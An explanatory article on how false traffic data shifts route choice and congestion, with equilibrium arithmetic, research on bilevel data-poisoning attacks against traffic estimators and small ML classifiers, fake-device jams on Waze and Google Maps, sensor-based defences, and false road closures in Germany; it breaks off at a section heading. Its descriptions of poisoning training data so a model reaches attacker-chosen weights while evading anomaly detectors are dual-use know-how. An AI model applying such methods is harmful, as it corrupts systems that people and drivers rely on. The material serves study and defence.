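# Poisoned traffic estimates, route choice and congestion, and what they show about AI systems that reshape their own inputs

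## How traffic data, route choice and congestion act on one another

A navigation service, such as Google Maps or Waze, recommends driving routes based on current and predicted traffic. To do this, it needs a traffic-state estimate, which is an estimate of speeds, travel times, flows or queues on the roads that the operator computes from sensor and phone data. Many drivers follow the recommendations, and their cars become part of the traffic that the service measures next. Engineers call this a feedback loop, a cycle in which a system's outputs change its later inputs.

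This loop now covers much of the world's driving. *Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks* (Toso, Frasca and Kibangou, 2023) puts Google Maps at over 2 billion monthly users, and the Chinese service Gaode Map at 730 million in 2022. At that scale a wrong estimate can move real traffic, whether the error comes from a fault, a prank or an attack. Some AI systems have the same circular structure, in which people respond to a deployed model and engineers train the next model on those responses. In both settings it matters whether an error dies away, persists or grows. Road traffic is easier to analyse, because a few lines of arithmetic describe each step of the loop.

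### From phone to road and back

The loop starts with measurements of traffic. In an undated account of the data behind its road information, Google says its most critical source is aggregated, anonymised data from Google Maps, which show how fast vehicles are moving in real time. It combines these with historical patterns for each road and time of day, information from partners such as local transportation departments, and users' reports of crashes and construction. Estimates for short routes rely largely on live data, while estimates for the distant parts of long routes, and for roads where few phones are reporting, rely more on historical patterns.

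*Google Maps 101* (Lau, 2020) explains that current speeds do not show what a road will be like 10, 20 or 50 minutes into a journey, so a machine-learning model predicts future conditions from live and historical data. The routing program then compares the predicted times of the available routes, and also considers the quality, size and directness of the roads. Its recommendation therefore depends on each road's perceived travel time, meaning the time that a driver or routing program estimates for it, whether or not the estimate is correct.

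Most models of route choice use a logit rule, under which the share of drivers on a route falls smoothly as its displayed time rises relative to the alternatives. One parameter sets how sharply drivers react. At zero they choose at random, and at very high values almost everyone takes the route with the shortest displayed time. Real drivers fall somewhere in between. *Braess' paradox in the age of traffic information* (2020) cites a GPS study in which only about a third of road users chose the fastest available path, and adds that many drivers systematically misperceive travel times.

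The chosen routes add up to flows, the flows determine the actual travel times, and app users' phones report those times back. *Traffic flow splitting from crowdsourced digital route choice support* (Storch, Schröder and Timme, 2020) models this as a daily cycle for commuters. In the model, the operator's new estimate is a weighted average of the latest observations and the old estimate. If both weights are one half, a false delay of 20 minutes shrinks to 10 minutes one update after the corruption stops, then to 5, and so on.

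That self-correction works only if someone drives the road. When no app user in the model took a road, the operator had no fresh data for it, and an outdated, overly high estimate of its travel time kept users away even though the road was quick. Eventually a driver or two tried it by chance. The estimate fell, about 70% of the app users switched to the road together, and it jammed, which drove the estimate up again. Storch and colleagues call this an informational lock-in cycle. A service that falls back on historical patterns, as Google's does, is partly protected against this, provided the historical data are sound.

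### Poisoned live inputs and poisoned training data

Data poisoning means deliberately corrupting data that an estimator or model relies on. AI security uses the term more narrowly than traffic research does, and the difference affects how long an error lasts. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses it only for attacks at the training stage, in which an adversary inserts or modifies some of the samples a model learns from. If an adversary alters the inputs to a trained model in use, NIST calls the attack evasion.

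Traffic researchers usually use "poisoning" to mean falsifying live inputs. Pan and Zhu (2022), in *On Poisoned Wardrop Equilibrium in Congestion Games*, use the term for attacks that falsify the traffic conditions reaching a navigation platform, which then recommends the wrong paths. Even an excellent model that nobody has tampered with can send drivers the wrong way if the current reading is false.

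A false live reading affects the traffic estimate for as long as the attacker keeps supplying it, and then until it drops out of the operator's averaging. Corrupted training data change the model itself, so the error appears even on clean inputs and lasts until someone retrains or repairs the model. In navigation the two can overlap, because this week's live readings become next week's historical data. Lau reports that after the pandemic disrupted normal traffic, Google updated its models to prioritize patterns from the last two to four weeks. A false jam kept up for weeks could in principle become part of the record of normal traffic on that road, although Lau describes no such case.

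### User equilibrium, system optimum and the delay curve

To see what false data change, we need to know where traffic settles when the data are true. The usual answer goes back to the transport researcher John Wardrop, who proposed two principles in 1952. Under the first, each driver minimises his or her own travel time. The result is a user equilibrium (also called a Wardrop equilibrium), in which no driver can save time by switching route. All the routes in use between two places then take equally long, and no unused route is quicker. Under the second principle, drivers cooperate to minimise their total travel time, and the result is a system optimum.

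These patterns differ because a driver who joins a busy road experiences the delay there but ignores the extra delay their car causes everyone else. The system optimum minimises the sum, over all roads, of flow times travel time. The user equilibrium minimises a different sum, named after the economist Martin Beckmann, which replaces flow times travel time with the area under each road's delay curve from zero up to its flow. This area includes the travel time each additional car faces when it joins, but not the delay it adds for the cars already there. False data alter the delay curves in this calculation, which is how Pan and Zhu could compute an equilibrium under attack for the Sioux Falls road network.

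The standard delay curve is the BPR function, named after the US Bureau of Public Roads:

t = t0(1 + a(q/C)^b)

In this formula, t is the travel time, t0 the travel time on an empty road, q the flow and C the capacity, while a and b set how much and how abruptly congestion increases travel time. The exponent b is commonly 4, which keeps travel time nearly flat over a wide range of flows and then makes it rise steeply. With a at 0.15, travel takes 15% longer than on an empty road when flow is at capacity, 76% longer at one and a half times capacity, and 240% longer at twice capacity.

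Researchers usually measure the inefficiency of selfish routing by the price of anarchy, which is total travel time at the user equilibrium divided by total travel time at the system optimum. In a classic example from the economist Arthur Pigou, drivers choose between two roads. One always takes an hour, and the other takes an hour if everybody uses it and proportionally less if fewer do. At equilibrium everybody takes the second road and travels for an hour, but an even split would reduce the average to 45 minutes. The ratio is 4/3, the highest possible for any network whose delay curves are straight lines. For curves with the fourth power, such as the BPR function, the limit is about 2.15.

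Benita, Bilò and colleagues (2020) argue in *Data-Driven Models of Selfish Routing* that the worst cases behind those limits are artificial. Pigou's second road takes no time when empty, so the alternative is infinitely longer, and real commuters never consider such a detour. In a large Singapore movement dataset, close to 80% of commuters kept to routes that would take less than twice as long as the shortest route if the roads were empty. If routes are restricted in this way, the limit for fourth-power curves drops from 2.15 to 1.70, and to 1.37 where the routes share no junctions. Benita and colleagues also cite earlier measurements that put real traffic close to the optimum.

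Other work finds more room for improvement. *The Evolution of Eco-routing under Population Growth* (2026) reports a 2016 finding that socially optimal routing would cut time losses by 15–30%. Time losses are only the travel time added by congestion, so the percentage saving in total travel time is smaller. The model used in the 2016 work produced city-wide congestion levels that tracked the TomTom traffic index fairly well (R² = 0.758). Because so many drivers miss the fastest path, the user equilibrium is best treated as an approximation of aggregate traffic, since it predicts individual drivers' routes poorly.

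### A false delay on one of two roads

In a simple example, 3,000 vehicles an hour travel between two towns. When x vehicles an hour use a road, the trip takes 10 + x/100 minutes on road A and 20 + x/100 minutes on road B. At equilibrium, 2,000 drivers use A and 1,000 use B. Each trip then takes 30 minutes on either road, and the total travel time for one hour's traffic is 90,000 vehicle-minutes.

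Suppose somebody feeds the navigation service a false delay on road A and, for the moment, that all drivers believe the service. Drivers then switch roads until the two perceived travel times are equal, with the false delay counted in road A's time.

| False delay on A (minutes) | Vehicles on A | True time on A (minutes) | True time on B (minutes) | Total (vehicle-minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
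| 0 | 2,000 | 30 | 30 | 90,000 |
| 5 | 1,750 | 27.5 | 32.5 | 88,750 |
| 10 | 1,500 | 25 | 35 | 90,000 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 20 | 40 | 100,000 |
| 40 | 0 | 10 | 50 | 150,000 |

Each minute of false delay on road A moves 50 vehicles to road B. When one vehicle switches, A becomes faster by its slope, 1/100 of a minute, and B becomes slower by its slope, also 1/100, so the true gap in A's favour grows by 1/50 of a minute. Drivers stop leaving A once this gap cancels the false delay. The number of vehicles that switch therefore equals the false delay divided by the sum of the two slopes, and 20 minutes divided by 1/50 gives 1,000 vehicles.

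A false delay of 5 minutes on A improves traffic because drivers ignore the delay they cause others. At the equilibrium with accurate data, one more car on A delays 2,000 others by 1/100 of a minute each, or 20 vehicle-minutes in total, while one more car on B adds only 10. Too many drivers therefore use A, and a small false delay corrects this much as a toll would. The total of 88,750 in the table is the system optimum, so the price of anarchy is only 1.014. Google has openly used the same method. Arora and Kreidieh (2026), in *The power of collaboration*, report that the company changed the perceived cost of congested segments and gave under 2% of trips a different recommendation, and that speeds on those segments rose by a median of around 2%.

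In this example the total is 90,000 − 500d + 50d², where d is the false delay in minutes. The gain grows in proportion to d but the harm grows with its square, so they cancel at 10 minutes, and beyond that the total rises at an increasing rate. The theoretical limit of 4/3 times the optimum, for delays that rise linearly with traffic, does not apply here because it assumes that drivers respond to true times. At a false delay of 40 minutes the total is 1.69 times the optimum.

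### When only some drivers use the app

So far, every driver has believed the service. Now suppose adoption, the share of drivers who follow it, is below 100%, and the other drivers know the true times. The service still displays 20 false minutes on road A.

With 1,000 app users, all of them take road B, which would carry 1,000 vehicles even without the false estimate. The 2,000 informed drivers take A, both roads take 30 minutes, and total travel time stays at 90,000 minutes. The false estimate changes only which drivers use each road. With fewer app users the result is the same, because enough informed drivers take B to bring its total to 1,000.

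Beyond that point, all the informed drivers are already on A, so each additional app user adds one vehicle to B beyond the number in the honest equilibrium. Total travel time dips to 88,750 vehicle-minutes at 1,250 users, returns to 90,000 at 1,500, and reaches 100,000 at 2,000, where the falsehood has its full effect. Further adoption adds nothing, because app users then perceive equal travel times on the two routes and some of them stay on A. With 2,000 app users, each of them needs 40 minutes on B, while the 1,000 other drivers need 20 minutes on A.

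Adoption thus works as a threshold, and the threshold depends heavily on what the other drivers know. The model of Toso and colleagues assumes that these drivers have fixed preferences instead of knowledge. If the 2,000 drivers without the app in the example always divide two to one between A and B, nobody replaces the 1,000 app users who avoid A. Flow on A drops to about 1,333, and the total rises to roughly 92,200. Most real drivers probably fall between these assumptions. They notice an unusually bad commute and adapt over days, but they cannot see what happened on the road they did not take.

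This kind of countermovement also occurs when the information is accurate. *Informational Braess' Paradox* (2016) analyses networks in which some drivers learn of additional routes and move towards one part of the network, and others respond by moving away from it. In some layouts, the newly informed drivers end up worse off than before.

Researchers disagree about whether widespread use of accurate apps helps traffic as a whole. Arora, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps*, simulated Salt Lake City and found that users of the app saved 6.5% of travel time on average, or 12.5% where it found them a different route. The study comes from Google, relates to traffic during the pandemic, and gives figures only for users. Storch and colleagues looked at all drivers on a version of Pigou's two roads and found that the app never reduced average travel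 time and often increased it, even where users gained. Toso and colleagues found a further problem that equilibrium models miss. In their model, when many drivers use the app and follow it closely, some traffic cannot enter the preferred road and queues at the origin, although the two roads together have room for it. Both results come from two-route networks, so they establish a mechanism but provide little evidence of its size in a city.

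### Loop gain

The table of false delays gives the end points of an adjustment. To describe the adjustment itself, let e be the error in flow, that is, the number of vehicles that the falsehood keeps off road A. Suppose that the corruption contributes a steady error b on every trip round the loop, and that the loop returns the previous error multiplied by a factor k, the loop gain. Then

next error = b + k × (previous error)

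Starting from zero, the error is b after one round, b + kb after two, b + kb + k²b after three, and so on. If k is between −1 and 1, the added terms shrink toward zero and the error settles at b/(1 − k). Under the same condition, a corruption that occurs only once fades away, falling to k times its original value after one round and k² times after two. The formula also applies to a model that engineers keep retraining on data changed by its own deployment, where each round is a retraining instead of a drive.

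Amplification, a final error larger than the same corruption would cause if the loop were cut, requires a positive k. At k = 0.5, the final error is twice b. A Stanford University text on early radio gives examples with higher gains. A loop gain of 0.9 multiplies an amplifier's output by ten, and one of 0.99 multiplies it by a hundred, which is how the inventor Edwin Armstrong got so much amplification from a single vacuum tube. With a negative k of −0.5, the error settles at two thirds of b.

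In road traffic, congestion makes k negative. Cars that leave road A make it faster and make B slower. The service measures this change, because only the 20 added minutes in its data are false, and its new estimate brings some drivers back to A. Suppose that 25 drivers change road for each minute of perceived difference. The false 20 minutes first push 500 vehicles off A. Their departure gives A a real advantage of 10 minutes, which brings 250 back, so k is −0.5 and the shift settles at 333 vehicles. If drivers are more responsive, both the first push and the pull back are stronger, and the final shift approaches the 1,000 vehicles of the equilibrium calculation.

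Feedback from new measurements halves the number of drivers who leave A. If the service froze its display at 50 minutes for A and 30 for B and stopped measuring, all 2,000 drivers on A would eventually leave, assuming they responded fully, and total travel time would reach 150,000 vehicle-minutes. With measurement running, 1,000 leave and the total is 100,000.

Feedback does not remove the error in a poisoned traffic estimate, and control theory explains why. Boyd's *Feedback control systems* gives the example of a controller that corrects the temperature of a heated plate. Feedback with a strength of 10 divides the effect of a disturbance by 11, so an error of 5°F becomes 0.45°F. But if the sensor is wrong, the controller responds to the faulty reading, and ten elevenths of the sensor's error passes into the actual temperature. Åström (2019), in *Feedback Fundamentals*, likewise lists feeding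 measurement noise into the system as one of the bad properties of feedback. A poisoned traffic estimate is a sensor fault, and in the equilibrium of the two-road example, all of it passes through. A false delay of 20 minutes on road A makes road B actually 20 minutes slower than A.

Negative feedback can also be too strong. If k is below −1, each correction overshoots by more than the last, so the error alternates in sign and keeps growing. Traffic can still reach the balance point if few enough drivers revise their choice in each round. At k = −9, for instance, the share must be less than one in five. Bianchin and Pasqualetti (2020), in *Routing Apps May Deteriorate Performance in Traffic Networks*, found such oscillations in a model where drivers generally adopt routing apps, and proposed damping them by regulating the rate at which travellers react to congestion.

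Old data have a similar effect. Krall, Burg and colleagues (2021), in *Obscuring digital route choice information prevents delay-induced congestion*, simulated two identical roads with traffic at about 85% of what they could carry. With fresh information, a small imbalance between the roads died out. Once the information was older than a critical age, drivers kept choosing the road that had been faster earlier, and the swings grew until both roads jammed, although nobody had falsified the data. Averaging the data over a longer period helped when the delay was long but did harm when it was short, because averaging adds delay. In simulations on a grid of streets, withholding the outdated information from some drivers also let the network carry more traffic.

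### The size of the shift and its cost

A negative loop gain limits how many vehicles a false traffic estimate diverts, but not how much delay they cause. Where delay rises steeply with traffic volume, diverting even a few vehicles can add a lot of delay.

Before the attack, roads A and B take the same time. Afterwards B is slower and A is faster, and at the new equilibrium the slowdown and the speed-up add up to the false delay. Total travel time changes by B's new flow times its slowdown, minus A's new flow times its speed-up. In the example, that is 2,000 × 10 − 1,000 × 10, or 10,000 vehicle-minutes. The slowdown and the speed-up are equal there only because the two roads have equal slopes.

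Suppose instead that A is a wide road that takes 28 + x/1,000 minutes, and that B follows a BPR function with an empty-road time of 20 minutes, a capacity of 1,000 vehicles an hour, a = 0.5 and b = 4. Without false data, the equilibrium is the same as before, with 2,000 vehicles on A, 1,000 on B, and every trip taking 30 minutes. A false delay of 20 minutes on A now diverts only about 313 vehicles, because B slows down so sharply that the other drivers stay on A. Measured in flow, the loop damps the attack far more than it did with the straight-line roads.

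Yet B now takes almost 50 minutes, and the drivers on A save about 20 seconds each. The total rises from 90,000 to roughly 115,300 vehicle-minutes. That increase is two and a half times as large as in the first example, even though less than a third as many cars are diverted. Each diverted car adds about 81 vehicle-minutes to the total, compared with 10 in the first example. Even a small false delay on A does harm on these roads, because an extra car delays others most on B. The number of cars that a false report diverts is therefore a poor measure of the time drivers lose.

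## Corrupting the traffic estimate: research attacks and fake traffic on live maps

The two-road example assumed false delays of up to 40 minutes. In practice, the size of the error an attacker can create depends on how the operator estimates traffic from phone and sensor reports, and on how many genuine reports it receives alongside the false ones. Engineers have calculated the most damaging small change to a dataset, assuming the attacker knows everything about the estimator. Students, security researchers and an artist have fed false reports to live navigation services and watched what the map displayed.

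### An attack as two nested optimisation problems

Many traffic-state estimates are solutions of an optimisation problem, and Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Data poisoning attacks on traffic state estimation and prediction*, build their model of an attack on this fact. The estimator has data x, such as the travel times of individual vehicles, and looks for the parameters y that fit them best:

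minimise g(x, y) over y, subject to constraints on y

Here g measures the misfit between model and data. The constraints express what engineers already know about traffic, for instance how fast a queue can plausibly clear. Write ŷ(x) for the solution. The attacker then solves a second problem on top of the first:

maximise G(x, ŷ(x)) over x, subject to |x − x̄| ≤ δ

The true data are x̄, and G is the attacker's goal, such as the distance between the false estimate and the true one. The limit δ keeps the changes small enough to escape notice. Further constraints keep the false data physically plausible, so that no car leaves a junction before the car in front of it. This is a bilevel problem, because each choice of x in the upper problem requires solving the lower problem again.

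The attacker in this model has complete knowledge of the data and the estimator. Wang and colleagues concede that this assumption may be unrealistic in many settings, but defend it as a way to find the worst case. An attacker without inside knowledge would probably achieve less.

How far the estimate can move depends on a property called Lipschitz continuity. An estimator has it near the true data if there is a finite number K such that

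|ŷ(x) − ŷ(x̄)| ≤ K|x − x̄|

A change of size δ in the data then moves the estimate by at most Kδ. Wang and colleagues recommend that engineers check this property when they design an estimator. To show what can go wrong, they construct an artificial regression in which changing one reading by one unit changes the fitted slope from 1,960 to −206. A finite K limits the damage but does not prevent an attack, and both traffic models they attacked successfully are Lipschitz continuous.

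### Kinks and semi-derivatives

The usual way to solve the attacker's problem is to compute a gradient, the direction in which a small change in the data raises G fastest. This requires the estimate to respond smoothly to the data. Constraints break that smoothness because the estimate's rate of change can switch abruptly when it reaches a constraint, even though the estimate itself doesn't jump.

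Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks against ITS Applications with Provable Convergence*, give a minimal example. Suppose the estimator must choose the smallest y that is at least x and at least −x. Its answer is y = |x|, which has a kink at zero, so it has no gradient there. An attacker who starts at zero and wants to maximise x + 2|x| can still compare the two directions. Increasing x gains 3 per unit and decreasing it gains 1, so the attacker increases x. These one-sided rates of change are called semi-derivatives.

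To find how a real estimator's output responds to a small data change in any chosen direction, the 2024 method replaces the estimation problem near its current solution with a simpler one that has a quadratic objective and linear constraints, then solves it. The theorem behind this step requires that the constraints that currently bind are independent of one another and that the objective curves upwards in the directions they leave open. In each round of the attack, the attacker finds the most sensitive data point, moves it a little in the best direction and fits the model again.

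A small calculation shows why the kinks matter for traffic. Suppose five cars arrive at a red light ten seconds apart and wait 46, 38, 30, 22 and 14 seconds. The best-fitting straight line falls by 0.8 seconds of delay for each second of arrival time and reaches zero 37.5 seconds after the third car arrives. A car arriving at that moment would meet no queue, so a later zero means a longer estimated queue. If a false report adds 5 seconds to the last car's delay, the line falls by only 0.7 seconds per second and reaches zero 44.3 seconds after the third car arrives.

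Suppose the estimator allows no slope flatter than 0.7, because a flatter line would mean that the queue clears implausibly slowly. Adding another 5 seconds to the last car's delay would push the zero to 53.3 seconds without this limit, but only to 45.7 with it, because the line can only shift upwards. An attacker who overlooked the limit might instead take 5 seconds off the first car's delay, which would ordinarily also flatten the line. At the limit, this lowers the whole line and pulls the zero back to 42.9 seconds, undoing part of the attack.

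### Queue lengths at a traffic signal

The first application in the 2024 study has this form. It takes real travel times that mobile sensors recorded at a junction with traffic lights, and fits a line to those from each signal cycle. The attack poisons live inputs, because the operator estimates each queue from the latest cars.

An improved gradient attack did as well as the semi-derivative attack for the first twelve rounds. In the thirteenth, the slope reached its limit. The semi-derivative attack then kept adding error, though more slowly, while the gradient attack began to reduce its own effect around the seventeenth round. Random noise added almost no error. Cars at the head and tail of the queue had the most influence because they affect the slope most.

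Wang and colleagues also tried three statistical methods that limit the influence of outliers, but none reliably identified the false data or repaired the estimate. They describe the changes to the data as small but give no number for δ. In their later study of defences, *Infrastructure-enabled Defense Methods against Data Poisoning Attacks on Traffic State Estimation*, Wang, Wang and Ban used the same attack and found that estimated queue lengths were wrong by 26% on average in a simulation and by 54% on recorded vehicle trajectories.

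The 2024 study also simulated a junction where adaptive signals set green times from the estimated queues. The attack increased total delay by 8% on average at medium demand and by 15% at high demand. It had no effect at low demand because no queue formed. The extra delay came from badly timed signals, so the result shows that a false estimate can harm traffic even if no driver changes route, but it does not indicate how many drivers would.

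### Training data and a chosen target

The second application attacks the training data of a support vector machine, a model that separates two classes of examples with a straight boundary. This one learns to tell cars from trucks by how much their acceleration and deceleration vary in GPS records. Trained on clean data, it gave these two features weights of −11.2 and −2.5, so it relied mainly on acceleration. The attacker wanted it to treat both features as equally important.

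Slightly moving six data points was enough to reach the target. The gradient attack stopped after a few rounds without reaching it, and random noise barely affected the boundary. Anomaly detectors trained on clean data did not flag the six points. When the attacker added new examples instead of altering old ones, the semi-derivative method needed nine additions and an older method needed only four, but the detectors caught all of the older method's additions. Wang and colleagues judged success by the feature weights, which do not show how many vehicles the altered model would misclassify. They expected consequences for traffic estimation and control but did not measure any.

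The 2025 paper develops this idea of steering a model to a chosen target. The attacker first specifies the parameters that the victim's model should end up with, then alters the training data until training produces them. The target must be attainable, meaning that some permitted set of altered data would lead to it. Under further assumptions, the distance to the target shrinks by at least a fixed proportion in every round:

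distance after k rounds ≤ (1 − σ/L)^k × initial distance

Distance here means the attacker's objective, the squared difference between the current and target parameters. The numbers σ and L are lower and upper limits on how sharply this objective curves as the data change. If L is ten times σ, each round removes at least a tenth of the remaining distance, and 22 rounds remove more than 90% of the initial distance.

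The assumption that σ is above zero is strong, because it requires the objective to curve upwards in every direction in which the data can move. In a support vector machine, small changes to examples far from the boundary do not change the model, so the objective is flat in those directions. The theorem also assumes that the attacker can move all the data at once in the best direction, whereas the algorithm in the experiment moves one point per round. The guarantee therefore does not strictly cover the attack that Wang and colleagues ran.

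That attack nevertheless worked against a model that predicts lane changes from sideways speed and the gap to the car ahead, using trajectories from the US-101 highway. The model's weights on the two features were −7.64 and −13.34, and small changes to four data points made them equal. The gradient method again stalled early. Both papers show that a few well-chosen changes can greatly alter small, simple models. Wang and colleagues leave neural networks, which may have many solutions for the same data, to future work.

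### False jams on Waze

Attackers of live services have had no such knowledge of the estimator, but they have had easy access, because navigation services take most of their data from strangers' phones. One person can therefore run many fake devices, which security researchers call a Sybil attack.

In 2014, students at the Technion in Haifa faked traffic on Waze, which then had about 50 million users. Ben Sinai, Partush and colleagues report in *Exploiting Social Navigation* that 15 simulated drivers were enough to create a false jam on a campus road. The map showed the road in red with an average speed of 8 km/h. Waze also changed its suggested route across the campus from a 1.5 km route taking 3 minutes to a 1.6 km route taking 4 minutes. The jam stayed on the map for roughly 20 minutes after the simulated drivers stopped.

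Ben Sinai and colleagues claim only that they could "potentially" send real users another way. They chose the campus to limit the effect on the public, and they report no traffic counts. Press reports made larger claims. Gravé-Lazi wrote in *Technion students find way to hack Waze, create fake traffic jams* that the jam lasted for hours and caused motorists to leave their planned routes, and Ghermezian wrote in *Israeli Students Hack GPS App Waze to Create Fake Traffic Jam* of thousands of fake users. According to Hayadan's *Female students at the Technion carried out a cyber attack on "Waze"*, the students' supervisors informed Waze, which replied that it was looking into ways to prevent such attacks.

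A team at the University of California, Santa Barbara, tested the same service more systematically. *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2015) found that a single simulated car could make a jam appear on the map if no real users were on the road. This held on three types of road in Texas and on 18 more roads in five other US states and British Columbia.

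When fast and slow vehicles reported from the same road, Waze gave extra weight to the majority. Under the formula the Santa Barbara team inferred, three cars at 10 mph and one at 30 mph produce an estimate of about 11 mph, although their average speed is 15. With three cars at 30 mph and one at 10, the estimate is about 29 mph instead of 25. This weighting reduces the influence of fake devices while honest drivers outnumber them, but increases it once the fake devices are in the majority.

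Honest reports also determine how long the error lasts. A false jam stayed on the map for 25 to 30 minutes if nobody else drove past, but disappeared within 2 to 5 minutes once the estimated speed returned to normal. A false jam that keeps the app's users off a road could therefore prolong itself, as in the lock-in cycle that Storch and colleagues modelled.

False jams on Waze did not appear on Google Maps, but false reports of accidents and construction did. In a test with the team's own account, Waze redirected a trip around a false jam when the detour was quicker. To protect the public, the team ran its experiments on remote roads, mostly between 3 and 5 in the morning, and stopped whenever a real user came near. As a result, it could not measure how real traffic would respond.

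Later work on fake devices has mostly classified the possible attacks and looked for defences. In *Road Traffic Poisoning of Navigation Apps*, Raponi, Sciancalepore and colleagues (2020) point out that an attacker could also make a jammed road look clear. The demonstrations on live maps all produced false jams, but the opposite error can add more travel time. In the two-road example, too many drivers already use road A. Making A look 10 minutes faster than it is raises total travel time from 90,000 to 100,000 vehicle-minutes, the same increase that a false delay of 20 minutes causes.

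*On the Impact of Sybil-based Attacks on Mobile Crowdsensing for Transportation* (2025) cites successful attacks on the traffic-state estimates of Google Maps and Waze. *Digital Eyes on the Road* (2026) describes how an attacker could add "ghost cars" to a navigation service by simulating the phones that report them.

### Ninety-nine phones in Berlin

The best-known false jam used 99 real smartphones. In a video released in February 2020, the artist Simon Weckert pulls them through Berlin in a red handcart, including past Google's offices, while Google Maps shows the streets as congested. Weckert told Android Authority (*One year, 99 phones*, 2020) that the idea came from a May Day demonstration, where the app had shown a huge jam on a street full of people with no moving cars nearby. The estimate can therefore be wrong without an attacker, as it also is when a map shows an open road as closed.

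Google did not dispute the stunt. In a statement published by 9to5Google, the company said it could distinguish cars from motorcycles in several countries but had not "quite cracked traveling by wagon". Others repeated the experiment, in one case with only 20 phones. According to MobyGeek's *How Google Maps Recognizes And Shows Traffic Jams On Its Map*, one car driving past at normal speed was enough to change how the map displayed the false jam.

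Claims about the effect on real traffic come from the artist's side. The project page for *Google Maps Hacks*, which includes a text by Ahlert (2020), states that turning a green street red sends cars along another route. Weckert said in Vice's *This Man Created Traffic Jams on Google Maps Using a Red Wagon* that the stunt could even cause a real jam elsewhere in the city. Neither source gives a traffic count or names a diverted driver. The effect is also hard to check afterwards because Weckert has kept the date secret to protect the phone owners' accounts. Raponi and colleagues give the date as 1 February 2020, which may be when the video appeared.

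### Checking phones against wired sensors

In Boyd's example of the heated plate, feedback could not correct a faulty sensor, but a second sensor beyond the attacker's reach can at least reveal such a fault. For traffic, the obvious candidates are loop detectors, which are coils of wire under the road surface that register passing vehicles and send data by cable.

The defence study by Wang and colleagues uses loop detectors and signal data to make a second estimate of each queue. An algorithm then checks whether the phone-based estimate differs from the second one more than normal. If so, the system replaces the phone-based estimate with the second one or combines the two, and searches for the vehicles that supplied the false data. Wang and colleagues tested this on a simulated junction and on recorded trajectories from real streets.

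| Result | Simulation | Recorded trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked signal cycles detected | 96% | 95% |
| Average queue error under attack | 26% | 54% |
| Average queue error after correction | 4% | 8% |
| Falsified vehicles identified | 92% | 74% |

The three statistical methods that failed in the 2024 study failed again, and their errors grew as the attacker made more changes. With the loop detectors, the error stayed within 8%. Identifying individual falsified vehicles was harder because the false readings differ little from measurement noise. Comparing data from two junctions raised the share of falsified vehicles found by about 30%. A related dissertation, *Data Poisoning Attacks in Transportation and Infrastructure-Enabled Defense Methods* (Wang, 2023), found that the same simple type of detector also worked against stealthy falsification of vehicles' GPS positions.

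These results depend on the assumption that nobody can tamper with the wired sensors. Raponi and colleagues, who also recommend checking phone data against city sensors, warn that attackers may hack or physically alter roadside devices, and that such systems are expensive and raise privacy concerns. On the recorded data, about one alarm in eleven was false, raised for a cycle that nobody had attacked. The most serious limit is coverage. Secure sensors are sparse, so the check would miss a false jam on a side street without a loop detector. Wang and colleagues left the case of missing sensors to later work.

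Sensors can't be placed everywhere, so their locations matter. In *Sensing Resource Allocation Against Data-Poisoning Attacks in Traffic Routing*, Yu, Thorpe and colleagues (2024) group possible attacks by the routing response each requires, so sensors don't need to distinguish attacks within a group. They then choose the roads where sensors would best tell the groups apart, and demonstrate the method on a model of Anaheim, California, with more than 900 road links. Software can also compare existing sensors' readings with those of their neighbours, as the trained detector in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph-Based Traffic Forecasting* (2026) does.

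### From a false jam to a change in traffic

The live demonstrations show that outsiders could put false jams on two major services and, on Waze, change the recommended route. Traffic shifts only if drivers heading for the road with the false jam see the new recommendation and follow it, and other drivers don't take their place. In the two-road example, informed drivers did take their place when few people used the app. The map would look just as alarming if no traffic shifted.

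Warnings about larger effects rest mostly on reasoning. Wang, Wang and Ban write in their survey, *Data Poisoning Attacks in Intelligent Transportation Systems*, that false travel times could send drivers onto congested roads and worsen congestion or even cause gridlock. But they knew of only one study that had assessed the risk of such attacks by considering both their likelihood and their impact on the transport system.

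Measuring a shift in traffic would require vehicle counts on the road falsely reported as congested and on its alternatives, during the false report and at comparable times without one. Neither the Waze experiments nor the Berlin walk produced such counts, so they do not show whether a wrong estimate changed the traffic pattern.

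## False road closures on Google Maps in Germany and Scotland, 2025 and 2026

In three later incidents, Google Maps showed open main roads as closed, and drivers changed course. The incidents affected motorways across Germany on 29 May 2025, the A3 near Wiesbaden on 10 March 2026, and the A9 in Perthshire, Scotland, in September 2026. No report contains evidence of an attack. All three appear to be faults, unlike the deliberate false jams on Waze and in Berlin, but drivers respond to a false map in the same way whether it comes from a fault or an attack.

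### Motorways across Germany, 29 May 2025

The false closures appeared on Ascension Day, a public holiday at the start of a four-day weekend. The Guardian's *Chaos on German autobahns as Google Maps wrongly says they are closed* (2025) describes drivers who opened the app and found a mass of red dots representing stop signs. According to Thubron, in *German roads thrown into chaos after Google Maps mislabels highways as closed*, the dots covered major roads in the west, north, south-west and centre of Germany. DPA's *Google Maps causes 'chaos' in Germany by falsely reporting motorways closed* (2025) adds that the error seemed to extend to parts of Belgium and the Netherlands. Police in Hamburg, Frankfurt, Mainz and North Rhine-Westphalia told DPA that they could not confirm the closures.

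Many drivers looked for other routes, and Thubron reports huge jams and delays on the smaller roads they chose. Brussels Signal's *If Germans invaded Belgium (again), would they use Google Maps?* (2025) places the worst congestion on secondary roads in Berlin, Frankfurt and Hamburg, with traffic also backing up in the Belgian and Dutch border regions. The false closures lasted only a few hours. By Thursday afternoon the map showed only real closures, according to Engadget's *Google Maps falsely told drivers in Germany that roads across the country* (2025).

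Accounts differ mainly in how certain they are about the cause. Google told DPA that it was reviewing the information and removing incorrect closures, but would not comment on specific cases. It said only that its map information comes from third-party providers, public sources and users. Engadget calls the fault a technical error in its subheading, but its article says it is unclear whether the app malfunctioned or "something more nefarious" happened. Belanger (2025), in *Google Maps can’t explain why it falsely labeled German autobahns as closed*, also treats the cause as unknown.

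Thubron notes that Apple Maps, Waze and ordinary traffic reports all showed traffic moving freely on the motorways. Google owns Waze, so the fault probably lay in data or software that Google Maps and Waze do not share. False closures in so many places at once also look more like a bad data feed or a software fault than mistaken reports by individual users, though neither inference rules out tampering.

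### The A3 near Wiesbaden, 10 March 2026

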